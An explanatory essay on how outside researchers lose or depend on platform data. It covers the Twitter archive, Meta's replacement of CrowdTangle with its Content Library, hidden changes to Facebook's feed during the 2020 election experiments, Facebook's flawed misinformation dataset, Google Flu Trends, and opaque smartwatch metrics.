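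In December 2017, the Library announced that it would stop collecting everything at the end of the year and keep only selected posts, for example about elections. In its white paper (Library of Congress (2017)), the Library explained that the volume of posts had grown enormously and that it received only text, although many posts now depended on pictures or video. It kept the text of the first twelve years but left it closed, with "no projected timetable" for opening it. About six years later, when a reader of the announcement asked whether anything had changed, the Library referred the reader to its reference librarians.

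The Library of Congress had agreed to remove deleted and private posts from its Twitter archive, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Library of Congress Will Stop Archiving Twitter*, and in 2017 it still had to agree with Twitter on how to handle deletions. Even if the archive opened, it might therefore have many of the same gaps as a rehydrated dataset.

### The right to delete and the need to check

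There is a good case for letting deleted posts disappear. Most Twitter users do not know that researchers may collect what they write, and people change their minds about what they want to be public. EU data protection law gives them a right to have personal data erased in many circumstances. Publishing only IDs respects this without any effort by the researcher, because an ID can no longer be used to retrieve a post once its author deletes it. Twitter said it refused to supply deleted posts to protect user privacy, and it made services that archived them, including PostGhost, shut down.

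This argument covers only part of the loss, however. Küpfer estimates that Twitter caused just over half of the loss of violent posts by suspending accounts, and that users caused the rest by deleting posts, closing their accounts or restricting them to approved followers. The sharing rule treats both cases alike, although suspended users have not asked for their posts to be forgotten. It also makes research on the material that the company chose to remove the hardest for outsiders to check.

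Many such posts, however, threaten or insult named people, and putting them in a public file could hurt those people again. Someone checking a study only needs to read the posts, so a secure archive with conditions on access would mostly be enough. Posts that their authors deleted are harder to handle. An archive could erase the text but keep the label that the first team gave it, which would respect the author's decision and leave the totals intact. X's current rules make even this difficult, because they also require researchers to delete their stored copies of suspended users' posts. TikTok has a similar rule, and asks researchers to refresh their data at least every 15 days and remove whatever is no longer available.

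## CrowdTangle and the tool Meta put in its place

In August 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, closed CrowdTangle, a free tool for following public posts, and told researchers to apply for access to its replacement, the Meta Content Library. Meta did not start charging for research data, as X did, and the library holds kinds of data that CrowdTangle never had. But far fewer people are allowed to use it, and researchers must do their larger analyses on remote computers that Meta or an approved archive runs.

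### What CrowdTangle showed

Brandon Silverman and Matt Garmur founded CrowdTangle in 2011 or 2012 (accounts differ) to build tools for online activists. When that failed, they built a dashboard that showed publishers which posts on Facebook pages were getting the most engagement (reactions, comments and shares), according to Platformer's *How CrowdTangle predicted the future*. News sites used the dashboard to find out what was popular, and often to copy it. Facebook bought the company in November 2016 and made the tool free.

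Researchers could also use CrowdTangle to search public posts for a phrase, track the performance of each page on a list, and see a post's engagement build up in 15-minute steps. The website required no programming, and programmers could collect posts through an API. *The COVID-19 Infodemic* (2020) used the API to gather over 37 million English posts about the pandemic from more than 140,000 public pages and groups. At that time CrowdTangle covered over six million pages and groups, including all those with at least 100,000 followers or members, and users could ask for smaller ones to be added. The researchers warned that requests from people who monitored unreliable sources might have given those sources too much weight in the data.

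CrowdTangle users studied Russian influence operations, the QAnon conspiracy theory, false claims about COVID and good practice for comedians on Facebook (Kerr, 2024, *Meta shutters tool used to fight disinformation, despite outcry*). In 2020 Meta gave election boards in every US state access so they could spot misinformation about voting. The Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about posts, often turned to CrowdTangle when the company refused its requests for data.

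### How the tool embarrassed its owner

In 2020 Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, set up an automated Twitter account called @FacebooksTop10 with help from Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino. Every day it listed the US Facebook pages whose links had attracted the most engagement. Partisan outlets and right-wing commentators such as Ben Shapiro and Dan Bongino regularly dominated the list, according to a joint investigation in the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR), *Meta Is Getting Rid of CrowdTangle* (2024). The list cast doubt on the belief, held by many conservatives at the time, that Facebook was suppressing their posts.

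Advertisers and policymakers called Facebook to ask about the list. Executives replied that the list measured engagement and that reach, the number of people who see a post, was the fairer measure. By that measure, they said, the news most people saw was much more centrist.

The executives had a point that reactions don't show how many people saw a post. If 10 million people saw a post about a storm and 20,000 reacted, while 1 million saw an angry political post and 50,000 reacted, CrowdTangle would rank the political post first, even though ten times as many people saw the storm post. But Facebook did not regularly publish reach figures, so outsiders could not check the executives' claims.

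In the summer of 2021 Meta broke up the team that ran CrowdTangle, and in 2022 it stopped accepting new users. Roose told Platformer that executives killed the tool because journalists had access to its data. The order of events fits his explanation, but Roose is not a neutral witness, and his friend and podcast co-host wrote the Platformer article.

On 14 March 2024 Meta told users that CrowdTangle would close on 14 August. *A window into Facebook closes as Meta sets a date* (Nieman Lab, 2024) reports that users would lose access to the website, the API, the browser extension and the historical data. Meta gave five months' notice, far more than Twitter's seven days, but the closing date fell less than three months before a US presidential election. Dozens of groups asked Meta to wait until January 2025. *Meta axes misinformation monitor CrowdTangle despite watchdog warnings ahead of U.S.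 election* (Ortutay, 2024) quotes letters from the Mozilla Foundation and others, and more than 50,000 people signed similar appeals. The European Commission, which had opened proceedings against Meta in April, also objected. Meta added dashboards for each EU country but did not change the closing date.

### Who may use the Content Library

Meta introduced the library in November 2023 after testing it with a small group of researchers. Applicants had to belong to an academic institution or a non-profit that does research. The Inter-university Consortium for Political and Social Research (ICPSR), a data archive at the University of Michigan, reviewed each application. For API access, it also required ethics board approval, signatures from the applicant's institution and evidence of technical skills.

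In December 2025 Meta handed the reviews to CASD, a French centre for secure access to data (Meta, 2025). A lead researcher fills in a form on Meta's website, in English, describing the project and the data it needs. CASD takes two to three weeks to review the form against eligibility rules that Meta wrote, and rejects it if it is still incomplete after two requests for more information. Meta then takes another two to three weeks and emails the result. Meta describes this second stage both as "processing" and as a review, so it is unclear how much discretion the company keeps.

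Access lasts two years, and a lead researcher who moves to another university must apply again.

These rules excluded most journalists, who had been among CrowdTangle's main users. Meta gave access to the fact-checkers who work with it, and told commercial newsrooms to use paid services such as NewsWhip or Meta's own business tools. Several hundred researchers had access to the library in March 2024, compared with CrowdTangle's tens of thousands of users.

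Eligible researchers also had trouble getting access to the library. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed CrowdTangle users in May 2024. Iyer (2024), in *Researchers Consider the Impact of Meta's CrowdTangle Shutdown*, reports 36 responses from 34 organisations. Thirty-two respondents expected the closure to hinder their work. Eleven had applied to the library, and four had been successful. The numbers are small, and some of the other seven may still have been waiting for an answer.

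### Which accounts it covers

The library has expanded since its launch, when it covered Instagram's business accounts but not personal ones. In January 2024 Meta added public personal accounts that had a verified badge or at least 50,000 followers. It lowered the follower minimum to 25,000 in April 2024, 1,000 in November 2024 and 100 in November 2025. Business and creator accounts have no follower minimum, and neither do Facebook pages and groups.

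The library still lacks some public material. It has nothing from China, North Korea, South Korea or Togo, and it may omit age-restricted posts, which Meta does not consider publicly accessible. It shows view counts only for posts with more than 100 views, and shows no counts for Facebook posts before 2017 or Instagram posts before October 2022.

| | Launch and early 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Researchers at academic and non-profit institutions | The same |
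| Who reviews applications | ICPSR | CASD, then a stage at Meta |
| Services covered | Facebook and Instagram | Also Threads (on the website only) and WhatsApp Channels |
| Instagram personal accounts | None, then those with a badge or 50,000 followers | Those with a badge or 100 followers |
| Downloads from the website | None | Posts by larger accounts or those with a badge |
| Raw data from the API | No export | No export |
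| Cost of the secure computer | Free | Free from Meta; $371 a month from the Michigan archive, plus $1,000 for new teams |

### Working in a controlled environment

On the library's website, researchers can search and read posts, and since 2024 they have been able to download some of them. Meta allows downloads from Facebook pages with at least 15,000 likes or followers, and from Facebook profiles and Instagram accounts with a badge or at least 25,000 followers. Posts from other accounts can only be read on screen.

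For larger studies, researchers use the API from inside a "clean room", a remote computer that they log in to through a browser or a virtual desktop. They write their programs, request posts and analyse them there. They can use Meta's clean room or one run by the Social Media Archive (SOMAR), part of ICPSR. A team that started at SOMAR in 2026 and stayed for the full two years would pay $9,904.

The two have different rules about what researchers may export. At SOMAR, staff check every table, chart and summary before releasing it, and ask researchers to submit requests at least ten business days before a deadline. When SOMAR's *FAQ* compared the two in 2025, Meta's system automatically exported code and charts but not tables or summary statistics, although Meta planned to add a review of other outputs. Neither lets researchers export the original posts.

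Researchers also have to delete posts that are no longer in the library, and SOMAR's users must do this every 180 days. On the first of each month, Meta automatically removes saved results and local files from its users' workspaces. Projects that study "systemic risks" in the EU, a category in the Digital Services Act, are exempt.

These restrictions make a study hard for others to check. The original team cannot publish the posts it analyzed, so anyone who wants to reproduce the analysis needs their own approved application. Since November 2024, researchers have been able to share a code that repeats a search exactly, but only with people who use the same clean room. Meta does not ask to read papers before publication.

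### The eleven-point comparison

Proof News, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University and the Algorithmic Transparency Institute conducted the CJR investigation. Less than five months before the 2024 US election, they compared the features of the two tools and interviewed researchers, including early testers of the library. They found eleven areas in which the library had fewer features than CrowdTangle.

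The library restricted exports, gave no direct links to public posts and had fewer collaboration features. Users could not follow a post's performance over time or see how the accounts on their own lists were doing. Giglietto's project, for example, used CrowdTangle to find groups of accounts that spread the same links in a coordinated way, and automatically sent the results to a spreadsheet for fact-checkers three times a day. The library did not permit this, and he said the @FacebooksTop10 account would have been impossible too.

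The library was better in other ways. It included comments and short videos, and it showed how many people had viewed a post, a figure that Facebook's executives had complained CrowdTangle left out. Lena Frischlich of the University of Southern Denmark, another early tester, said that Meta had made substantial changes after talking to researchers, but that a humanities researcher might have to hire a data scientist to use the API.

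A count of missing features does not show how much each one matters, and Meta has since added some of them. By 2026, users could build dashboards around chosen accounts and search for phrases of up to five words. But the library still updates view counts only about once a day at best, so researchers can no longer see how a rumour spreads in its first few hours, as they could with CrowdTangle's 15-minute intervals.

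### Tests of completeness

The investigators had compared the tools' features, but this comparison does not show whether a search returns all the posts it should. Meta has tested this itself by measuring "recall", the share of matching posts that a search finds. If 1,000 posts in the library contain a word and the search returns 990 of them, recall is 99%.

In November 2023 Meta tested lists of the top 1,000 results. For Facebook posts ranked by views, the median search returned only 63% of the posts that belonged on the list, so anyone using the library to rebuild a daily top ten at that time risked leaving out some of the most popular posts. In December 2024 Meta tested whole sets of results and reported a median of 99% for every type of content, with 96% or 97% for posts in the weaker searches. The two tests measured different things, so comparing them can't establish how much the ranked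 lists had improved.

Both tests also counted only content that Meta's rules allow into the library, so the absence of a public post from a personal account with 50 followers does not lower the score.

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, tested the library against posts collected directly from Instagram. They ran an account for an invented user from July to November 2024, set it to respond mainly to posts about the US election, and recorded everything Instagram sent to the browser in the account's Explore feed. They then looked for these posts in the library and calculated how many would pass each version of Meta's follower threshold.

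| Smallest account included | Posts in the feed that qualify |
|---|---|
| 25,000 followers | 50.65% |
| 1,000 followers | 88.55% |
| 100 followers | 97.53% |

Their headline figure for Instagram, that researchers can access about 50% of the posts shown to users, corresponds to the first row. Meta dropped that threshold for viewing in November 2024 but kept it for downloads, so the figure is a better guide to how much of such a feed a researcher could download in 2026. It may be too low even for downloads, because the calculation seems to have used only follower counts, and Meta makes exceptions for accounts with a badge. For viewing, the loss may also have been smaller than the table suggests if some of the small accounts belonged to businesses or creators, which had no follower minimum. All of these shares come from one account with a political feed.

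The library also leaves out much of the information that comes with a post. Bekavac and Mayer counted 236 data fields in what the browser received for a single Instagram post. The library's API provided 100 of them and its website showed 14. Judging by their names, some of the missing fields record fact-checks, content warnings and whether Instagram had limited a post's spread, but this is a guess because Meta does not document them. If it is right, a researcher using the library can read a false post but cannot tell whether Meta labelled it.

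The request limits are also tight. In any seven days, a researcher may make 1,000 queries and retrieve 500,000 records, plus 500,000 comments. That is a little over 2 million records a month, about a fifth of what Twitter's academic track provided for free. One very popular post could use up the weekly comment allowance. In the two feeds that Bekavac and Mayer collected, from Instagram and TikTok, the ten most discussed posts each had between 240,000 and 3.2 million comments.

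### Running the same search twice

A repeated search in the library may return different posts, because posts disappear from Meta's services as they do from Twitter. Bekavac and Mayer conclude that the same analysis, run at different times, may give substantially different results. Their measurements of disappearing posts come from TikTok, where 82% of the posts they had collected were still online on 17 February 2025 and 77% on 4 March. Political posts had disappeared more often than others.

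Meta also changed the default order of search results in November 2024. The API had listed the newest posts first unless the researcher chose another order, but version 5.0 listed the most viewed first. A program that collected the first 1,000 results would have returned recent posts in October and popular ones after moving to the new version, with no change to its code. Researchers could keep the old default only until December 2025, when Meta switched off version 4.0, the last to use it. Meta publishes a dated list of such changes, but a team has to read it to know why its results changed.

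Meta's *Disclosures and disclaimers* also warns that accuracy fluctuates and that the company may be unable to correct errors in older data.

### Meta's reasons and the objections

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, defended the change by calling CrowdTangle a "degrading tool" that measured only a small part of the activity on the platforms. He said the library was better in almost every way. In an August 2024 notice titled *CrowdTangle*, Meta said the library was designed to meet new legal duties to share data as well as its own privacy and security standards.

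Meta built the library to comply with Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to give certain researchers access to public data. The article does not require platforms to close tools that are open to more people. According to Platformer, Meta might have shut down CrowdTangle in 2022 if it had not needed something to meet the new rules.

The privacy argument is stronger for some of the library's contents than for CrowdTangle's. Ordinary people write the comments under a post, and many users with 100 followers do not expect strangers to study what they publish, so Meta has good reason to control who can search this material. CrowdTangle concentrated on large public pages and groups and did not include comments. Meta could have kept the strict conditions for the newer, more personal data and left the rest open to journalists.

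Researchers objected mainly to the timing and the loss of access. Ulrike Klinger of the European New School of Digital Studies told Nieman Lab that the emails announcing the closure gave users no guidance on what to do next. She also asked why Meta had not simply moved users to the library. Claire Pershan of the Mozilla Foundation said that access mattered more than the number of data points.

Silverman, who had signed one of the letters asking Meta to wait, thought journalists and campaign groups needed live data most, because academic research is "just too slow". But companies had once chosen whether to offer researchers anything, and the law now required many of them to, including some that never had. "In the end, it's a trade I'm actually happy with," he told Platformer. Commercial newsrooms that had relied on CrowdTangle gained little, since the new right belongs to researchers and non-profit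 groups.

### Series that began on CrowdTangle

Changing tools also disrupts studies that track the same thing for years. *Building a Media Ecosystem Observatory from Scratch* (2025) describes a Canadian project that collected Facebook posts through CrowdTangle from early 2022. The project's Facebook series ends on 14 August 2024 because the Meta Content Library did not fit its system, which needs the posts on its own computers, and the team could not build an alternative in time. For Instagram, the team wrote a program that collects posts from the website. It found no systematic differences from the earlier data but considers this method more fragile.

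A team that gets access to the library can continue its series, but the numbers may jump for reasons unrelated to what people post. Suppose a team counts posts about vaccines by personal accounts and adds each month's count to its chart as the month ends. Each month, accounts with at least 25,000 followers publish 1,000 of these posts, accounts with 1,000 to 25,000 publish 300, and accounts with 100 to 1,000 publish 100. Suppose too that CrowdTangle covered only the first group.

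| Month | Tool | Smallest account covered | Posts counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | CrowdTangle | 25,000 followers | 1,000 |
| September 2024 | Library | 25,000 followers | 1,000 |
| January 2025 | Library | 1,000 followers | 1,300 |
| January 2026 | Library | 100 followers | 1,400 |

The chart shows a 40% rise in eighteen months, although people posted exactly as much as before. The team could avoid this by following a fixed list of large accounts in both tools. Recounting every month in the library would not solve the problem, because posts from 2022 have had longer to disappear than posts from 2026. The early months would come out too low, and the chart would again show growth that did not happen.

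Two tools may count the same posts differently. *Public versus Less-Public News Engagement on Facebook* (2023) compared interactions with news links in CrowdTangle and the Graph API, another of Facebook's data channels. CrowdTangle counted every post that contained a link, while the Graph API counted only posts that displayed a preview of the linked page. The researchers had to check each post to make the figures comparable. They still had to exclude 455 links that showed more interactions in public posts than in public and private posts combined, which is impossible.

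A team with an old CrowdTangle file cannot easily make that kind of check in the library, because the library gives each post a new ID and does not let users look up a post by its web address. Bekavac and Mayer therefore had to match posts by searching in bulk and checking doubtful cases by hand.

The best remedy would have been to run both tools side by side for a few months and measure the difference. Researchers could do this only between the library's launch and August 2024, and only a few hundred had been admitted by then. Meta has since changed the library's coverage twice.

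## Studies of systems that their owners change or describe

Researchers know when they have lost access to a platform, but problems are harder to notice when a company keeps cooperating. The company may change the system during a study, supply incorrect data, or have the power to block or delay publication of a finding.

### The 2020 election experiments

In early 2020, researchers at Facebook, now Meta, proposed a joint study of that year's US presidential election to Social Science One, an academic initiative for sharing company data with outside researchers. Two of its committee chairs recruited a team that totaled 17 academics, and Meta had no say in whom they chose. Meta paid the costs, recruited most participants and collected the data on their activity on Facebook and Instagram. The academics took no money from Meta for the project. The supplement to one of the project's papers, *The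 Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024), describes these arrangements.

Andrew Guess and colleagues ran an experiment on the algorithm that decides which posts appear first in a user's feed. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, they gave a randomly chosen group of consenting users a feed that showed the newest posts first, while a control group kept the ordinary feed. Because the choice was random, the researchers could attribute later differences between the groups to the feed.

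They published the results in *Science* in July 2023. People with the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on the platform than the control group. Their daily use was 37% above that of the average US user, compared with 73% above for the control group, according to the science news service Scimex. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the control group's feed than in the chronological one. The researchers found no significant effect on affective polarisation (how much people dislike the other political side) and concluded that algorithms "may not be the root cause" of growing polarisation. Meta cited the study as evidence that its platforms have less influence on politics than many people assume.

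### What Facebook changed during the study

Before the election, Facebook had prepared 63 emergency measures, known as "break the glass" measures, to slow the spread of harmful posts. Two days before the experiment began, *USA Today* reported that the company had contingency plans and would not discuss them. Some measures demoted a post in proportion to the probability, as estimated by Facebook's software, that the post broke the rules. If the software estimated a 70% chance that a post incited violence, it cut the post's distribution by 70%, according to *We Know a Little About Meta’s “Break Glass” Measures* (Jackson, 2024). Jackson had helped write a leaked congressional memo that describes 12 of the 63 measures.

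González-Bailón and colleagues reconstructed many of the dates from that memo, a book and press reports.

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 September | The experiment begins |
| 9 October | Facebook slows the spread of links to unfamiliar websites |
| 3 November | Election day |
| 5 November | Facebook demotes posts with keywords about voter fraud |
| 7 November | Facebook demotes news from publishers with low quality scores and promotes news from those with high scores |
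| 30 November | Facebook ends the voter-fraud measure |
| 10 December | Facebook ends the measures on links and news quality |
| 23 December | The experiment ends |

In early December, Facebook also switched off three measures too soon by mistake. It decided not to restore them because the error was "not likely to be obvious".

Guess and colleagues did not report these changes in their paper. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argue that the changes altered the control condition partway through the experiment. To estimate the effect, they used another Meta dataset, which counts how often users viewed links to news articles. They classified more than a thousand news outlets using an independent service's ratings of factual reporting, then calculated the share of views that untrustworthy outlets received each week. This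 share fell by about 24% after election day. Ratings from a second service gave similar results. They concluded that the emergency measures may account for a considerable part of the 40.9% gap.

The dates do not match exactly. Facebook ended the news-quality measure on 10 December and restored it only after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January, but the period of lower exposure that Bagchi and colleagues identify continues through those weeks, until 8 March 2021. Measures whose dates are still secret, or something other than the algorithm, might explain the mismatch.

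The project's own data also show large changes during the experiment. González-Bailón and colleagues followed about a billion posts that US adults had reshared. Daily views of widely shared posts that fact-checkers had rated false fell from about 50 million in July to almost none just before the election. Views jumped the day after the election, fell again, and rose once more as Facebook withdrew the emergency measures. The researchers date the first period of intensive moderation from 9 October to 10 December, nine of the experiment's thirteen weeks. Because views had been falling since July, the measures cannot explain the whole decline.

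The academics on the project had asked Meta for more details of the measures. Meta refused, saying that publishing them could make the measures less effective.

### What the experiment can still show

Jackson reports that Guess and colleagues stood by their process and results, and said they had described their findings as more nuanced than Meta suggested. They had also warned in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results, but readers could not have learned from this that Facebook had changed the system during the study.

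A rough calculation suggests that part of the result on untrustworthy content might hold even if the emergency measures caused the entire 24% drop and affected only the algorithmic feed. The untrustworthy share of the control group's feed was 59% of the share in the chronological feed. Without the measures, it would have been about 78% (59 divided by 0.76). Facebook's ordinary algorithm would still have shown a smaller share of untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, but the gap would have been about 22% instead of 41%.

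The true figure could be higher or lower. The measures were not in force for the whole experiment, so this calculation may correct too much. But Bagchi and colleagues point out that false stories may have surged around the election, which would have hidden part of the measures' effect. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently.

The emergency measures also cast doubt on the finding on polarisation. If the ordinary feed divides people by showing them inflammatory posts, the experiment would have underestimated the harm, because the measures removed some of those posts from the control group's feed. The same doubt applies to a companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, which cut the content 23,377 Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third during the same election. It found no detectable effect on eight measures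 of attitudes, such as affective polarisation and belief in false claims.

Both experiments remain good evidence about what happened when researchers changed some people's feeds in the autumn of 2020, but they are less clear evidence about Facebook in an ordinary year.

A later experiment on X, described in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), suggests another reason for caution. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned active users to a chronological or algorithmic feed for seven weeks. Neither switch affected affective polarisation. Moving people to the algorithmic feed made their political opinions more conservative, but moving them away from it had no comparable effect, partly because users kept following the activist accounts they had started to follow under the algorithm. Guess and colleagues tested only the move away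 from the algorithm, so their result does not rule out lasting effects from earlier years.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that the experiment also could not measure how ranking changes what people choose to post.

### The missing half of Facebook's US users

The dataset that Bagchi and colleagues used had been badly wrong a few years earlier. According to BlueSci (2020), Social Science One released a version in February 2020 with information on 38 million web addresses. For each address that users had shared publicly at least 100 times, it gave Facebook's totals for views, clicks, shares and reactions, which researchers had to take on trust. The totals were broken down by characteristics such as users' country, age, gender and political leaning.

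In August 2021, Facebook published its Widely Viewed Content Report, a public account of the most popular content on the platform. Fabio Giglietto, a social media researcher at the University of Urbino, found that the report did not match the dataset Facebook had given researchers, and he alerted the company, Engadget reported. Facebook then told researchers that the dataset's US figures left out roughly half of its US users, because they included only people who had engaged with enough political pages for Facebook to detect their political leanings.

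A Facebook spokesperson blamed a "technical error". The company also told researchers that the data for other countries were accurate, but it had itself supplied the faulty figures.

By then, researchers had been using the data for about two years. They had used it in numerous studies of false and misleading information, according to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021). Studies of US users were at risk because the missing half was not random. Nathaniel Persily, who had co-chaired Social Science One, called the error "a fundamental breach of promises", according to Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*.

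Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) reran a study they had published only weeks before the error became public, and reported the before-and-after comparison in an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*. The original study had compared the dataset with a representative sample from the research company Nielsen and found that the dataset exaggerated how much fake news people clicked on. This was because the dataset left out addresses with fewer than 100 public shares, and fake news is more likely to be shared publicly. The table gives the estimated shares of clicks on Facebook in December 2018.

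| Type of link | Facebook data, original | Facebook data, corrected | Nielsen sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 10% | 7% | 2.5% |
| Other news | 38% | 36% | 24% |
| Not news | 52% | 57% | 74% |

The original data overstated clicks on fake news by a factor of four and the corrected data by a factor of about three, so the team's main conclusion still held. If the missing users clicked on links about as often as the others, about 4% of their clicks went to fake news, since the average of 10% and 4% is 7%. The error made Facebook look worse than it was, so the company is unlikely to have introduced it to protect its reputation.

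The error would probably have done more damage to a study of how politically divided Facebook's US users were, because it left out people with no detectable political leaning.

### Google Flu Trends

Changes to Google's search engine caused problems for the company's own researchers. Google Flu Trends used people's searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, already published this figure, but usually about two weeks late. Google's engineers went through 50 million search terms to find those whose popularity best matched 1,152 past data points. They chose 45 terms, which Google never published.

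In February 2013, *Nature* reported that Google Flu Trends was predicting more than double the CDC's figure. In March 2014, David Lazer and three colleagues showed in *Science* that its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011.

Lazer and colleagues blame part of the error on how Google built the system. With so many search terms and so few data points, some terms will match the flu season by chance or because people search for them in winter, such as the terms about high school basketball that Google's engineers had to remove. The first version completely missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came outside the usual season, and was then revised. The engineers also did not use the CDC's recent figures. Over the test period, a simple forecast based on those figures alone had an average error 36% lower than that of Google Flu Trends, and combining the two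 cut the error of Google Flu Trends by about half.

Changes to the search service are the other part of the explanation. In June 2011, Google announced that it had begun suggesting additional search terms to users. In February 2012, it announced that searches for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough" would return possible diagnoses. Either change could increase flu-related searches without more people being ill. Suppose that 1,000 people search for "flu" in one week and 200 of them go on to search for a treatment. If Google starts suggesting treatments and that number rises to 400, the estimate from a model that counts treatment searches will double, although the number of sick people hasn't changed.

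Lazer and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence for this. Searches for flu treatments and for how to tell a cold from the flu closely tracked the system's errors. The long run of overestimates began two months after the first of the two announcements. Alarming news coverage in the 2012–13 season, which was usually blamed for sending healthy people to Google, cannot account for two years of errors, and earlier flu scares had not caused the same problem.

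The evidence is circumstantial, though. Google reported 86 changes to its search engine in June and July 2012 alone, so other changes may have mattered too. Lazer and colleagues could not rerun the system. Google's public tool for finding searches that track a given series of numbers worked only with national data, while the engineers had built Flu Trends from regional data. The tool also returned none of the sample terms that Google had published. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, the team's follow-up on the 2013–14 season, attributes the errors "at least in part" to the search changes. Without the original terms, outsiders could not work out how large that part was.

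### Power over what gets published

No company suppressed a result in any of these cases. The academics on the 2020 election project had negotiated rules against suppression. Meta publicly agreed not to approve or reject papers based on their findings. It could review a paper before publication, but could request changes only to protect confidential or personal information or to meet its legal obligations. The academic lead authors had the final say in any disagreement.

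Meta asked for two changes to the paper on how misinformation spread, and the supplement lists both. The draft had said that Meta had no data on users' race and ethnicity, and the company asked the team to say that it had limited data. Meta also asked the team to correct the description of its policy on accounts that repeatedly posted false content. Both changes look like corrections of fact, and readers can judge for themselves because the team disclosed them.

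Meta still had a great deal of influence over the project. Before the academics saw any results, it reviewed each proposed study for legal, privacy and feasibility problems. Its staff wrote the code that turned raw records into tables, and usually ran the first analyses. The academics checked the code, inspected samples through screen sharing, and repeated the analyses on Meta's own system when they could. Meta also decided whether there would be another study, and there was no such partnership for the 2024 election. Tucker and Allen (2025), in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, note that experiments on a platform's features generally need the company's help, which it rarely gives. (Joshua Tucker was one of the two chairs of the election project.)

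The project had appointed an outside observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin, who could attend meetings and read documents. Jackson reports that Wagner called the arrangement "independence by permission".

Outsiders can sometimes see that research is delayed without knowing why. The project registered 16 analysis plans. By December 2024, four years after the election, it had published six papers, according to a list by Tech Policy Press. Some plans may have led to no paper, and the team had decided to release results mainly after peer review, which is slow. No public evidence suggests that Meta held papers back. Outsiders know that other studies were planned only because the project registered them.

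### What outsiders can detect

| Fault | How an outsider can detect it | What can keep it hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The company alters the system | Compare its output over time with an independent measure, and match any jump to known changes | No independent measure exists, or the company keeps the dates secret |
| The company supplies wrong data | Compare the data with another source, including the company's other publications | Only the company measures the quantity |
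| The company blocks or delays a finding | Compare registered plans with published papers, and read the contract | The company rejects a study before anyone registers it |

Wrong data are the easiest of these to catch, as long as a second source exists. Giglietto found the error using only a report that Facebook had published for other reasons. The first version of Allen and colleagues' study contained an earlier clue. When they applied the 100-share limit to the Nielsen sample, 7% of clicks went to fake news, compared with 10% in Facebook's dataset. They wondered whether a difference such as mobile versus desktop use might explain the gap. The corrected Facebook figure was also 7%.

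That kind of check does not work when all the figures come from one company. In a statement reposted by Boing Boing, Social Science One's co-chairs and European advisory committee, which included Giglietto, called for independent auditors to verify platforms' data. Meta's tests of its Content Library have the same limitation because the company compares the library with its own records.

When a company changes its system, outsiders can often see that something changed but not why. Comparison with the CDC's figures revealed the error in Google Flu Trends but not its cause. Bagchi and colleagues found that views of untrustworthy news fell, but could not tie the drop to a particular measure. Their data also came from Meta, which had not updated that dataset since 2022.

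Researchers can reduce the damage by recording when they made each observation and reporting results for each week. If Guess and colleagues' paper had given the gap between the two feeds before and after 9 October, readers could have seen whether it widened when the emergency measures began. The project has deposited data at the University of Michigan's archive, so approved researchers may still be able to make this comparison if the files for this experiment include dates.

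A dated public record of major changes would help much more, and Bagchi and colleagues ask companies to publish one. They point out that researchers registered the Facebook experiment in advance, while platforms register nothing about their algorithms. Meta's argument that disclosure helps people evade its rules is reasonable while a measure is in force, but much weaker for measures it ended in 2020. A company could deposit the dates with an archive and release them later, much as the academics kept their analysis plans private until publication. Facebook has already compiled such a list for the 2020 measures and gave the full version, with dates, to the House committee that investigated the attack on the Capitol. The committee did not publish it.

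## Instruments whose workings the maker keeps secret

The maker of a measuring device decides how it turns a physical signal into a number. Many makers keep part of that method secret, and makers of software-run devices can change it with an update, much as Facebook changed its feed during the 2020 experiments. Scientists who use such a device often cannot find out how it produced a given number.

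### From a pulse to a score

A smartwatch measures the pulse by shining light into the wrist and recording how much comes back, which changes slightly with each heartbeat. Its software finds the beats and measures the gaps between them. It often summarises the gaps as heart rate variability (HRV), which describes how much they differ. Researchers use HRV as a sign of how well the nervous system regulates the heart.

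Heart rate variability (HRV) has two standard formulas. The standard deviation measures how widely the gaps between heartbeats spread around their average. RMSSD is the square root of the average squared difference between each gap and the next. The table applies both formulas to invented heartbeats.

| What the watch detects | Gaps between beats (milliseconds) | Standard deviation | RMSSD |
|---|---|---|---|
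| Every beat | 800, 850, 790, 860 | 30 | 61 |
| The same gaps in another order | 790, 800, 850, 860 | 30 | 30 |
| The beats in the first row, with one missed | 1,650, 790, 860 | 390 | 610 |

If the watch misses a single beat, it records two gaps between heartbeats as one, which makes both heart rate variability (HRV) results at least ten times larger. The software therefore needs a rule for discarding implausible gaps, but users usually cannot see it. Makers also rarely explain how they filter out arm movements or choose when the watch takes a reading. Formulas differ between companies too. When Google Health began sending data to Apple Health in August 2026, it left out HRV for this reason, according to Droid Life's *Google Health adds full Apple Health sync* (2026).

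Sleep estimates involve more guesswork. In a sleep laboratory, technicians record electrical activity from the brain, eyes and muscles. A watch measures only movement and pulse, and a machine-learning program estimates sleep stages from them. According to the review *Consumer Smartwatch Technology in Health and Performance Research*, watches commonly detect at least 95% of sleep but identify only 50% to 86% of each sleep stage correctly. The 95% figure is weak evidence of accuracy because a watch that labelled the whole night as sleep would score 100%, and watches tend to mistake lying awake for light sleep.

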